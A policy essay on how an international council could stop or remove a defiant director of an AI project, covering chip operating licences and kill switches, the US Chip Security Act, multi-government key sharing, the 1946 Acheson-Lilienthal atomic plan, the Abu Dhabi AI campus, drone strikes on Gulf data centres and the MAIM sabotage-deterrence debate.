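A controller is hard to stop from outside the building if she owns her data centre, has her own generators and commands loyal engineers. Some researchers and politicians therefore want AI chips to have built-in ways of stopping or tracing them. These hardware-enabled mechanisms could be operating licences that expire, location checks or remote off switches. The council in the earlier example would care most about the licence and the switch, because a dismissed director's chips will usually pass a location check.

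### How an operating licence would work

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers sketch an operating licence for data-centre chips in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Each chip would contain a security module, a small protected circuit that can block the rest of the chip. The module would first check the firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. The manufacturer would sign genuine firmware with a secret key, and the module would confirm the signature with a matching public key. If the firmware were altered or out of date, the module would block the chip, so owners would have to install security fixes.

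The module would also check for a valid operating licence, a signed message that names that particular chip and an expiry date. The owner would have to get a new licence from the manufacturer or a regulator before the old one expired. Otherwise, the module would block the chip.

The chip stops working when its licence expires, without anyone sending it a command. The director could disconnect her data centre from the internet to block outside commands, but her licences would still expire. Her administrator passwords would not let her make new ones, because that requires the issuer's secret key.

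However, a licence applies to a chip, not a person. An issuer that wants to stop only the director must know which chips are hers, and CNAS accepts that licences would need a system for tracking ownership. There would be little reason to disable chips she rents, because the cloud provider can close her account and give the machines to another customer. Licences would be most useful where she owns her chips and no landlord can lock her out.

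The issuer would also have to wait until the successor had the building and the passwords before restoring the licences. If the director still had both when the chips restarted, she would get her computing power back. Letting the licences lapse would not transfer either to the successor.

### Location checks and off-switches

Location verification only provides information about where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one popular method, in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip. The chip returns a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 750 kilometres away. A chip that close to a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot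 be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion may have caused the delay.

The method is also cheap. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The council might use it to find out whether the director had moved chips to a friendly country, but the check alone would not disable them. Brass and Aarne also describe "region locking", which disables a chip if the servers cannot confirm its location.

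With remote disabling, someone sends a signed command over the network and the chip stops at once, without the wait for a licence to expire. But the command has to reach the chip, and a director who expects it can disconnect the site first. Ansari treats withholding a licence as a form of remote disablement, since the chip stops either way. The difference is important for enforcing a dismissal, however, because a licence will still expire and stop the chip if the director has already disconnected her site.

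### 100,000 chips on 90-day licences

Suppose the director's project owns 100,000 chips with 90-day licences whose expiry dates are evenly spread, so about 1,111 licences run out each day. If the issuer stops renewing them, the share of chips still running after *t* days is 1 − *t*/90.

Suppose a supplier only refuses to deliver new chips. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, about 55 wear out each day.

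| Days after the cutoff | Chips running if renewals stop | Chips running if only deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 | 66,700 | 98,400 |
| 60 | 33,300 | 96,700 |
| 90 | 0 | 95,100 |
| 365 | 0 | 80,000 |

A real fleet would probably shrink even more slowly if deliveries stopped. AI developers have bought most of their chips recently, so few are near the end of their lives.

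Ninety days is still a long time for a director who can copy the weights in a few hours, and she needs only a small part of the fleet to run the model. Nvidia's leading data-centre chips have 288 gigabytes of memory each, so 28 of them can hold the eight terabytes of a four-trillion-parameter model, and perhaps 40 could run it comfortably. On day 89, with about 1,100 chips left, the director could still run about 27 copies. Weeks earlier, she would have lost the capacity to serve millions of users or train a large new model.

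One-week licences would stop the whole fleet within seven days, but if the issuer's computers failed for a week, every lawful user's chips would stop too. Ninety-day licences leave time to repair such a fault. The issuer could also give all the chips the same expiry date. The director would then keep her full capacity until that date, on average 45 days after a dismissal at a random moment, and lose all of it at once. Hospitals and firms that depend on the system would probably prefer staggered dates, since they could move their work as capacity fell.

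Some designs limit how much computation a chip can do, rather than how many days it can run. According to Ansari, the researcher James Petrie has proposed an allowance that falls with each computation and can be topped up only by a new licence. A dismissed director could make such an allowance last longer by leaving most of her chips idle. An allowance big enough for 90 days of constant work would last 900 days at a tenth of that rate. Anyone who wanted to use licences to enforce a dismissal would therefore also need them to expire on a set date.

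A lapsed licence need not stop a chip completely. Ansari describes a scheme from a RAND report in which chips fall back to 1% of their normal performance. The director's 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000. This would make the lock less dangerous to a lawful owner who accidentally missed a renewal, but a defiant owner would still have a working system, though a slow one.

### Rules that several governments would have to approve

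Petrie and colleagues have also designed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, a more ambitious scheme than a licence. As Ansari summarises it, a second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit beside the AI chip in an enclosure that detects tampering. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could count the computation in a training run or confirm which data the developer had used. It could also enforce rules, and the guarantees are called flexible because those rules can change after the chip has left the factory.

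A chip whose rules can change is risky for its owner unless the owner trusts whoever changes them. Petrie and colleagues propose that all or a majority of a defined set of governments must approve operating licences and certain steps in training. If rule changes needed the same approval, the United States could not switch off chips in Malaysia through an update on its own. The choice between all and a majority would matter a great deal to the council, because if every government had to agree, a single government allied with the director could block a new rule against her chips.

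The designers are confident that some version of their idea is feasible, but say early ones "may need to compromise on security" and that strong physical protection could take several years. They also think states would see fully automatic compliance checks on their chips as a violation of their sovereignty. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow down the AI chip.

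Petrie's separate design for an off-switch spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. The blocks would take up little room, because each has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

### What chips on sale can already do

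The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, already has several parts that a licence would need. Ansari, drawing on the RAND report, explains that Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory, and that the chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. The chip can also produce a signed report on its own state, which another computer can verify, and it has counters for calculations, data traffic and power use. But it has no function that blocks its use when a licence runs out, and Nvidia says none of its graphics processors has a kill switch. No other maker of AI chips is publicly known to sell one with such a lock.

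Ansari mentions a similar product for ordinary server processors, Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to unlock extra functions already built into the processors they had bought. Customers could do without those functions, but losing an operating licence could disable the whole chip.

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Those labelled "near-term" need engineering but no basic research, and those labelled "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype.

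| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Registry of chips and their owners | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Location checks built into tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Speculative |

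In December 2025 Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install it themselves, and it shows where each chip is but cannot disable any, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Because it was optional, smugglers could ignore it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, so that American officials can audit their chips. The tool then covered more than 100,000 chips, about half as many as SpaceX's Colossus 1 site holds. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites, but it has not said what will happen to customers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines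 attached*.

An operating licence would take much longer. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work. According to Ansari, they also estimated that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the locks. If the firms started in January 2027, the locks would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

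The locks would also have to resist tampering by the chips' owners, since someone who physically possesses a chip has a better chance of defeating its protections than someone who can reach it only over a network. CNAS therefore suggests starting with chips on which tampering leaves lasting evidence, combined with occasional inspections. Ansari thinks this is the right standard for a treaty, much as international nuclear inspectors look for signs of cheating. It suits governments that want to appear compliant, but a director who has openly refused to leave has no reason to hide her tampering and can turn the inspectors away. The council would need chips that prevent tampering, which CNAS expects in later generations.

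### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring location checks or similar controls on exported chips. The Chip Security Act grew partly out of a stronger proposal by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had worked as a physicist and designed chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

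The bill that Foster and others introduced in May 2025 required only the tracking. It also told the Commerce Department to consider further mechanisms, including a kill switch or a way to slow chips down, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. A marked-up draft from that July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), mentions a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The text that the bill's main House sponsor put forward in June 2026 does not include the study.

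The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which made the bill more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's version would let exporters verify chips' locations through on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, costing $12 million up to 2031. Ten people is a very small staff for monitoring millions of chips, so exporters would have to do much of the work.

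The sponsors then tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill. On 28 June, Huizenga offered a text for the House version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). In mid-July, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) relayed a report that senior senators would include the act in the Senate version. It was in that version by November, when the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work to keep it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By then, Congress was also angry about a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, had smuggled chips to China.

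On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks who said it had undergone "minimal changes". Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on the package.

### Whether the act would allow disabling

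The June text would give the commerce secretary a year to require that every covered chip sent abroad has a mechanism for checking whether someone has illegally diverted it. The mechanism could be a location check, a periodic audit or a sworn statement from a reliable American company, none of which would stop a chip from working. The secretary could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which might help the council if the director's project had sites outside the United States.

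Under one clause, the act does not direct the secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would limit a chip to certain places). This is weaker than a ban, since the secretary could argue that he may still require them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, summarised the committee's March version as ensuring that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips work.

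A later part of the text gives the secretary somewhat more discretion. Within two years, and then annually for three more, he would assess improvements to the mechanisms, including any method he considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". He could then require the improvements he had identified, which might include an operating licence. A chipmaker would reply in court that Congress had specifically said it was not asking for kill switches, and that the act is about detecting smuggling. The secretary would probably have the weaker case, because he would be relying on a general phrase against a specific one. He might do better to use his existing powers over export licences, which the act expressly leaves unchanged.

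Even a secretary who won that argument could not use the act against most controllers, because it exempts chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. If a controller's site were abroad, the checks would confirm that the chips were where their export licence said.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would come closer to the CNAS design. It would require operating licences for advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Foster's party will control the House from January, but the act took a year and a half to get this far even though it includes no power to disable chips.

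### Nvidia's objection and China's suspicion

Nvidia accepts tracking software that its customers install knowingly, but it rejects any built-in means of switching chips off. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 and that would have let the government decrypt messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access made people distrust it.

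CNAS had already answered part of this. An operating licence does not require secret monitoring, and the buyer would know about the licence from the start. The issuer could stop a chip but not read what it was processing, whereas the government's access to the Clipper Chip was meant for reading that data. CNAS also proposed applying licences mainly to specialised data-centre chips, so most of the medical scanners, cars and game consoles on Nvidia's list would be unaffected.

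Nvidia's objection about a single point of failure is better founded. Anyone who stole the licence key could issue licences to others, and an attacker who blocked renewals could stop the chips of every lawful user whose licence ran out. The manufacturer already has to protect its firmware-signing key, so the danger is not entirely new, but licensing would also make each chip depend on a regular renewal service. CNAS accepts that existing security features need strengthening and recommends prizes for people who find weaknesses in them.

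The council needs locks only on its own project's chips. Limiting them to those chips would avoid much of this danger, because a mistake in the renewal system would then stop only one project. The council could order chips with operating licences before it appointed a director. A manufacturer probably would not design such a chip for a single customer, though a buyer of 100,000 would have some bargaining power.

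The industry's other complaint, that tracking is untested and may not be feasible, has become less convincing. It came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course comply, though they never put this in writing and the company has not confirmed it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, points out that Nvidia has called software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already work on H100s. Nvidia has since made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers.

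China's government objected even to tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export rules. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the regulator asked whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, and that Nvidia firmly denied it. The accusation suited Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but a Chinese buyer would have good reason to avoid a chip that stopped working if American officials refused to license it.

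Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security circuits, which Chinese engineers could examine for hidden functions. That might settle whether a chip has a secret switch, but it would not reassure them about an openly declared switch to which somebody else holds the key.

### Other suppliers and older chips

If American chips had locks, some buyers would turn to suppliers whose chips had none. Huawei is the obvious candidate, though it cannot yet meet demand for its AI chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country. The Chip Security Act addresses this risk by letting the commerce secretary waive its requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness.

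CNAS suggests that the government could promise chip companies access to more export markets if they built in locks, because a chip that stops working in the wrong hands is safer to sell. It also points out that a few allied countries contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, so they could agree to put locks in all of those chips. Buyers would then have to accept a lock or an older kind of chip. This argument is strong while those countries keep their lead, but weakens as Huawei and its suppliers catch up.

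A controller who expects an attempt to remove her could more simply buy chips without locks while they are still available. Any AI chip now in use would be suitable. CNAS suggests that manufacturers could add an early form of licence to exported chips through a firmware update, but owners of working chips can decline to install it.

Older chips without locks would become less important fairly quickly. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold each year and every new chip has a lock, chips without one will provide 40% of that compute after a year, 16% after two years and about 6% after three. A developer that wanted to stay among the leaders would therefore soon depend on locked chips. But the older chips would still exist, and a director who only wanted to keep an existing model running would need very few of them.

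### Who would hold the signing keys

CNAS leaves open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would issue licences. The manufacturer would be the easiest choice because it already signs firmware and knows its chips, but it also sells to the controllers it might have to cut off. Nvidia, for example, would have to deny licences to a large customer, perhaps at the request of a council that buys nothing from it directly. Google designs most of the chips it uses, so a lock would be useless against Google's management if Google held the key.

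A chip manufacturer is not independent of its government. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and President Trump helped to arrange his return 11 days later, according to Eastland. If the White House told Nvidia to keep renewing a dismissed director's licences, Nvidia would find it hard to refuse.

The state that supplies the chips could hold the keys itself. The US Commerce Department already decides who may receive advanced chips abroad, and operating licences would let it withdraw permission after delivery. It could act against the director without any company's agreement. But the council would have to persuade the department to act, and Trump's reversal over ZTE in 2018 suggests that such a decision could easily become part of a trade deal.

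An international body could be a third keyholder, and for the council's own project that body could be the council. A council vote to dismiss the director would then be enough to stop her licences without help from Washington or Nvidia, though the council would still need someone to get her successor into the building.

The licence key would give the council little power if the manufacturer could sign new firmware that did not require a licence. A manufacturer that sided with the director, or obeyed a government that did, could unlock her chips this way, so the council would also need a say over firmware. Petrie's off-switch design avoids this problem by fixing the public key permanently in the chip's circuits. But then nobody could change the keyholder later, even if the council lost its key or a new treaty replaced the council with another body.

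Several governments could also share the power to sign licences, as Petrie and colleagues propose. If renewal needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the chips. With five governments, the possibilities include the following.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Smallest group that can keep the chips running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | All five governments |
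| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any three |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Any one |

If all five governments must sign, any one of them can shut the project down, even merely out of dislike. If one signature is enough, the director can stay in control with the support of a single government. Requiring a majority avoids both extremes, although the director could still do so by winning over three.

A remote off-switch reverses these effects. The chips keep running unless the governments act, so if all five had to sign the command, any one of them could protect the director by refusing. If the governments agreed on unanimity without settling whether it applied to renewing licences or to switching chips off, they could get the opposite of what they intended.

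Nobody has built a system of this kind for AI chips. Ansari's open questions include how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys and what should happen when one does not respond. If licences lasted 90 days and required five signatures, a government that was slow to form a cabinet after an election could halt a lawful project within three months, even though nobody had voted to dismiss its director.

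## Facilities in several countries: the 1946 atomic plan and AI data centres in the Gulf

In 1946 American officials faced a problem much like the council's. They wanted an international authority to own the world's most dangerous atomic plants, but the army of any country that hosted a plant could seize it. They proposed to spread the plants among many countries, so that no government would gain much by seizing those on its soil. A very large AI campus now under construction in Abu Dhabi raises the same question about what a host state can take or stop.

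### Atomic plants that no host could profitably seize

Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible for the plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, led the consultants who drafted it. They published it in March 1946 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Lilienthal's group did not think inspectors could enforce a ban on atomic weapons while states controlled the dangerous plants. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium mining, build and run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. States could operate safer reactors under licence.

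The authority's charter would set out how to distribute the plants among countries. All the important ones were then in the United States, so other governments had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The authority would build similar plants elsewhere until there was a rough balance. A host country could choose a plant's site within its territory and would get the electricity it produced.

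Lilienthal's group did not expect the authority to defend its plants against a host country's army, because a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". The group relied instead on having plants in several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs and be no worse off.

A seizure would also warn everyone else. Under the plan, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* summarises it, only the authority could lawfully do this work, so a government that took over a plant could not claim that it was doing so for ordinary purposes. The group estimated that the government would then need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war. The authority would lengthen the delay by keeping stocks small and "denaturing" them, or mixing the material so that nobody could use it directly in a bomb. Denaturing later proved much less protective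 than the group had hoped.

The scheme was meant to make seizing a plant pointless, and it included no way to remove a host country that had already seized one. It also included little for dealing with an official of the authority who refused to leave, beyond a suggestion that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the authority.

### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

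The financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the UN's new atomic energy commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift and certain penalties for any state that broke the rules. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto these penalties. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

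Five days later the Soviet Union made the opposite proposal, under which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and the veto would stay. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past a Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

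Baruch's attack on the veto made it easier for Moscow to refuse, though Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have rejected any version. Lilienthal's group had also given him a reason to refuse by assuring American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the plants would still be in the United States, which would be "in a favorable position". The balance would not protect other countries until it existed, so during the transition they would depend on the United States. An international AI project would start from a similar position, because about three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

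Spreading sites across countries would also protect an AI project less than an atomic one. Suppose the council's project had five equal data centres in five countries. A host that seized one would get a fifth of the computing power, and the other four could still train better models. But if the host captured a running site with working passwords, it could use the existing model the same day, giving the other countries no warning instead of a year's. The council could recreate some of the delay by keeping the encryption keys outside the host country, or by running only weaker models at the sites it trusted least.

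### Who owns and runs the Abu Dhabi campus

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. Its best-known part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, uses "Stargate UAE" for the whole campus and gives its area as 19.2 square kilometres. The minister's figure of more than $30bn is 50% higher than the first estimate. It probably excludes most of the chips, because the chips for five gigawatts would cost far more than that.

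G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is responsible for the buildings. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the company is closely connected to the host state. Khazna, a data-centre company in the G42 group, is building the site and will hand over capacity to customers. OpenAI said in 2025 that it and the American cloud company Oracle would operate Stargate UAE. The US Commerce Department also announced that American companies would run the data centres.

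Exporting Nvidia's advanced chips to the UAE requires an American licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42, on condition that G42 met strict security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish the detailed terms. The UAE had promised to tighten its own rules against diverting American technology. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts. American companies operating in the UAE get separate licences for the chips they use there.

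Very little of the campus is ready. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that the first advanced chips had arrived in the country (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August a Khazna executive said that his company had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and would hand over capacity before the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). By October this first phase was almost finished (El Colombiano, *Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*). These statements come mainly from people with an interest in the project, but even they do not claim that the campus is in full service. The first 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned total and could power perhaps 100,000 of the newest chips.

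### If the UAE and the United States disagreed

Suppose the council's director runs her system at the campus, on machines that an American company operates in a building that Khazna owns. The council dismisses her and asks both governments for help, but they take different sides. Each government could do the following on its own.

| Action | UAE alone | United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the building and remove people | Yes, with police | No |
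| Cut the electricity | Yes | No |
| Cut the site's network links | Yes | Only links it can reach outside the UAE |
| Close the director's account | Only with help from the operator's staff | Yes, by ordering the operator to do it |
| Stop new chips and spare parts | Only by blocking imports | Yes |
| Disable the installed chips remotely | No | No, with the chips now on sale |
| Put a successor in charge | Only with working passwords and willing engineers | Only if the UAE leaves the site open and connected |

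If the United States wanted to remove the director and the UAE wanted to keep her, Washington could order the operator to close her account. The UAE could send police to stop the operator's local staff from complying, or threaten to prosecute them if they did. The UAE might then have a building full of chips but no passwords, and American suppliers would refuse to repair the machines. If it had the passwords and loyal engineers, the site could keep running for years while slowly losing capacity.

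However, the UAE would put the rest of the campus at risk. With 96% of the planned capacity still unbuilt, nearly all of it depends on chips that Washington has not yet released. Otaiba described his country as "all in on American tech", so it has few alternatives ready. The American threat to withhold chips will weaken as the buildings fill up, but it will never disappear, because chips wear out and become outdated.

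If the UAE wanted the director out and the United States wanted to keep her, the site would stop much sooner, because the UAE could cut its power and network links within minutes. SunStar's *Amazon cloud hubs in UAE damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the authorities there cut power to a cluster of Amazon data centres after a fire. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reports that Amazon then had to wait for permission to restore it. The authorities were responding to an emergency, but they could do the same in a dispute over who runs a site.

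Even if the UAE stopped the campus, the director could, with American support, move her work to the much larger stock of chips in the United States. If the campus were the size of its first phase, she would lose about 250,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a seventh of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The UAE could also lose its supply of American chips in return. China had much more leverage over the Dutch authorities when it blocked exports from Nexperia's plants, because carmakers had no quick substitute for those chips.

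Either government could therefore stop much of the work at the site, but neither could put a successor in charge of a running system unless the other at least allowed it. The council would need the American government for the accounts and supplies, and the Emirati government for the power, the network and entry to the building.

### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

A state that is neither host nor supplier can also stop a data centre by attacking it. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE, and another drone exploded near a site in Bahrain. According to Goel (2026), in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, the company reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

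Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate sites with their own power and cooling, so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, more than this design could handle. Several large banks, two payments companies and the delivery platform Careem had disruptions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon would not comment on that claim.

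Six months later, on 15 September, Amazon told customers that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively" in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then the damage in the Bahrain region extended to several zones, and the region was effectively offline. Geo News (2026) also reported in *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* that several sites could not restart, and Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that customers in both countries had permanently lost data.

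Customers who had copies in another region could start again there. An attack on a defiant controller's data centre would have the same uneven effect. If the director had sent a copy of the weights abroad, she could recover. Her successor might find that the bombs had destroyed the only copy the council knew about, along with the data of any banks that shared the site.

The strikes did not stop construction at the Abu Dhabi campus. Khazna had already stored hundreds of pieces of equipment there, and its executive said all its existing data centres had stayed in operation. Customers asked whether the company was still building. Otaiba promised that the UAE would "harden what needs hardening". Hardening could protect the data centres against drones, but it would also make them harder for anyone else to shut down by force.

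### Deterring AI dominance by threatening sabotage

Some writers want states to threaten such attacks deliberately. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project to avoid being permanently dominated. If every state expected this, none would try to build superintelligence alone. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

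Under MAIM, states would start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rival governments to discuss these steps in advance, so that a small act of sabotage doesn't look like the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

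The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough to make such threats work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that spies can count chips and buildings but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. A government might also bomb a harmless project, for instance because it thought a national cloud service's chips were meant for building superintelligence. Spying could also raise tensions, since an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

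Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence would involve these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and regular talks. This is a reasonable defence of their proposals, but it makes MAIM depend on inspections that rival states have not agreed to. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both articles.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection, and that a state which refused all talks would reveal its intentions. That might slow a determined rival but would not necessarily stop it.

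Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and knowing who attacked. Wildeford contrasts the two kinds of deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because states would sabotage a project before it succeeded. They add that the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. But a government could still blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

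*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that AI systems could improve themselves within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats threats of sabotage as one possible future but expresses considerable uncertainty about its stability.

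Dispersed computing power weakens the threat further. Arnold notes that many laboratories work at several sites, which increases the number of places a spy has to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and the strikes in the Gulf showed that drones can disable large facilities. But the small number of chips needed to run an existing model would be much harder to find.

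MAIM was designed to deter states and would be a poor way to remove the council's director. Foreign governments might attack her data centre because they feared the system, regardless of whether her dismissal was valid. They might also attack it after her successor had taken over, because satellite images do not show who is in charge. At best, sabotage would stop or weaken the system while both women still claimed to run it.

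### What the council could ask of a host state

The council would probably ask for the kind of immunity that international organisations already have, to protect its project from the host state. A 1946 convention makes the UN's premises inviolable and protects its property from search and confiscation. Under a 1947 agreement, American officers may enter the New York headquarters only with the Secretary-General's consent. The United States also promised to use its powers to keep the site supplied with electricity and other services. Estonia obtained similar protection in 2017 for servers in Luxembourg that hold copies of its government data.

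A lawful director would need this immunity, because without it the host could threaten her with a raid or a power cut until she ran the system as it wished. But a dismissed director who refused to leave could use the same immunity to keep the host's police out.

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, lived in Ecuador's embassy in London for almost seven years while British police waited to arrest him. They entered only in April 2019, after Ecuador withdrew his asylum and its ambassador invited them in. Ecuador's government could end the protection because the ambassador obeyed it. At the council's data centre, the director might be the person whose consent the police needed to enter.

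The host agreement should therefore give the power of consent to the council. Similarly, under the UN convention, the Secretary-General can waive UN staff's immunity from legal proceedings, but the Security Council can waive the Secretary-General's own. The agreement could also require the police to admit the successor within a day of receiving formal notice that the council had dismissed the director.

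If the director disputed the vote, the agreement could give a named court a few days to check only whether the council had followed its own voting rules. Lilienthal's group suggested a similar role for an international court when the authority suspected a state of hiding a plant. The authority would show the court that it had good grounds for suspicion, and the court could then ask the state to let the authority's inspectors in.

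To stop the director from copying the weights in those few days, the council would want the host to cut the site's outgoing network links as soon as it received the notice, but leave the power on. Hospitals and firms using the site would lose service unless another site could take over. The host would also need permission to cut the power in a fire, and the agreement would have to set a deadline for restoring it, so that the host could not use a minor safety problem to keep the system offline.

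The United States would have to accept these terms too, at least for a site with American chips and an American operator. Its export licences could name the project as the user, so they would stay valid when the director changed. Otherwise, the United States might forbid the operator to serve the new director even after the host had admitted her.

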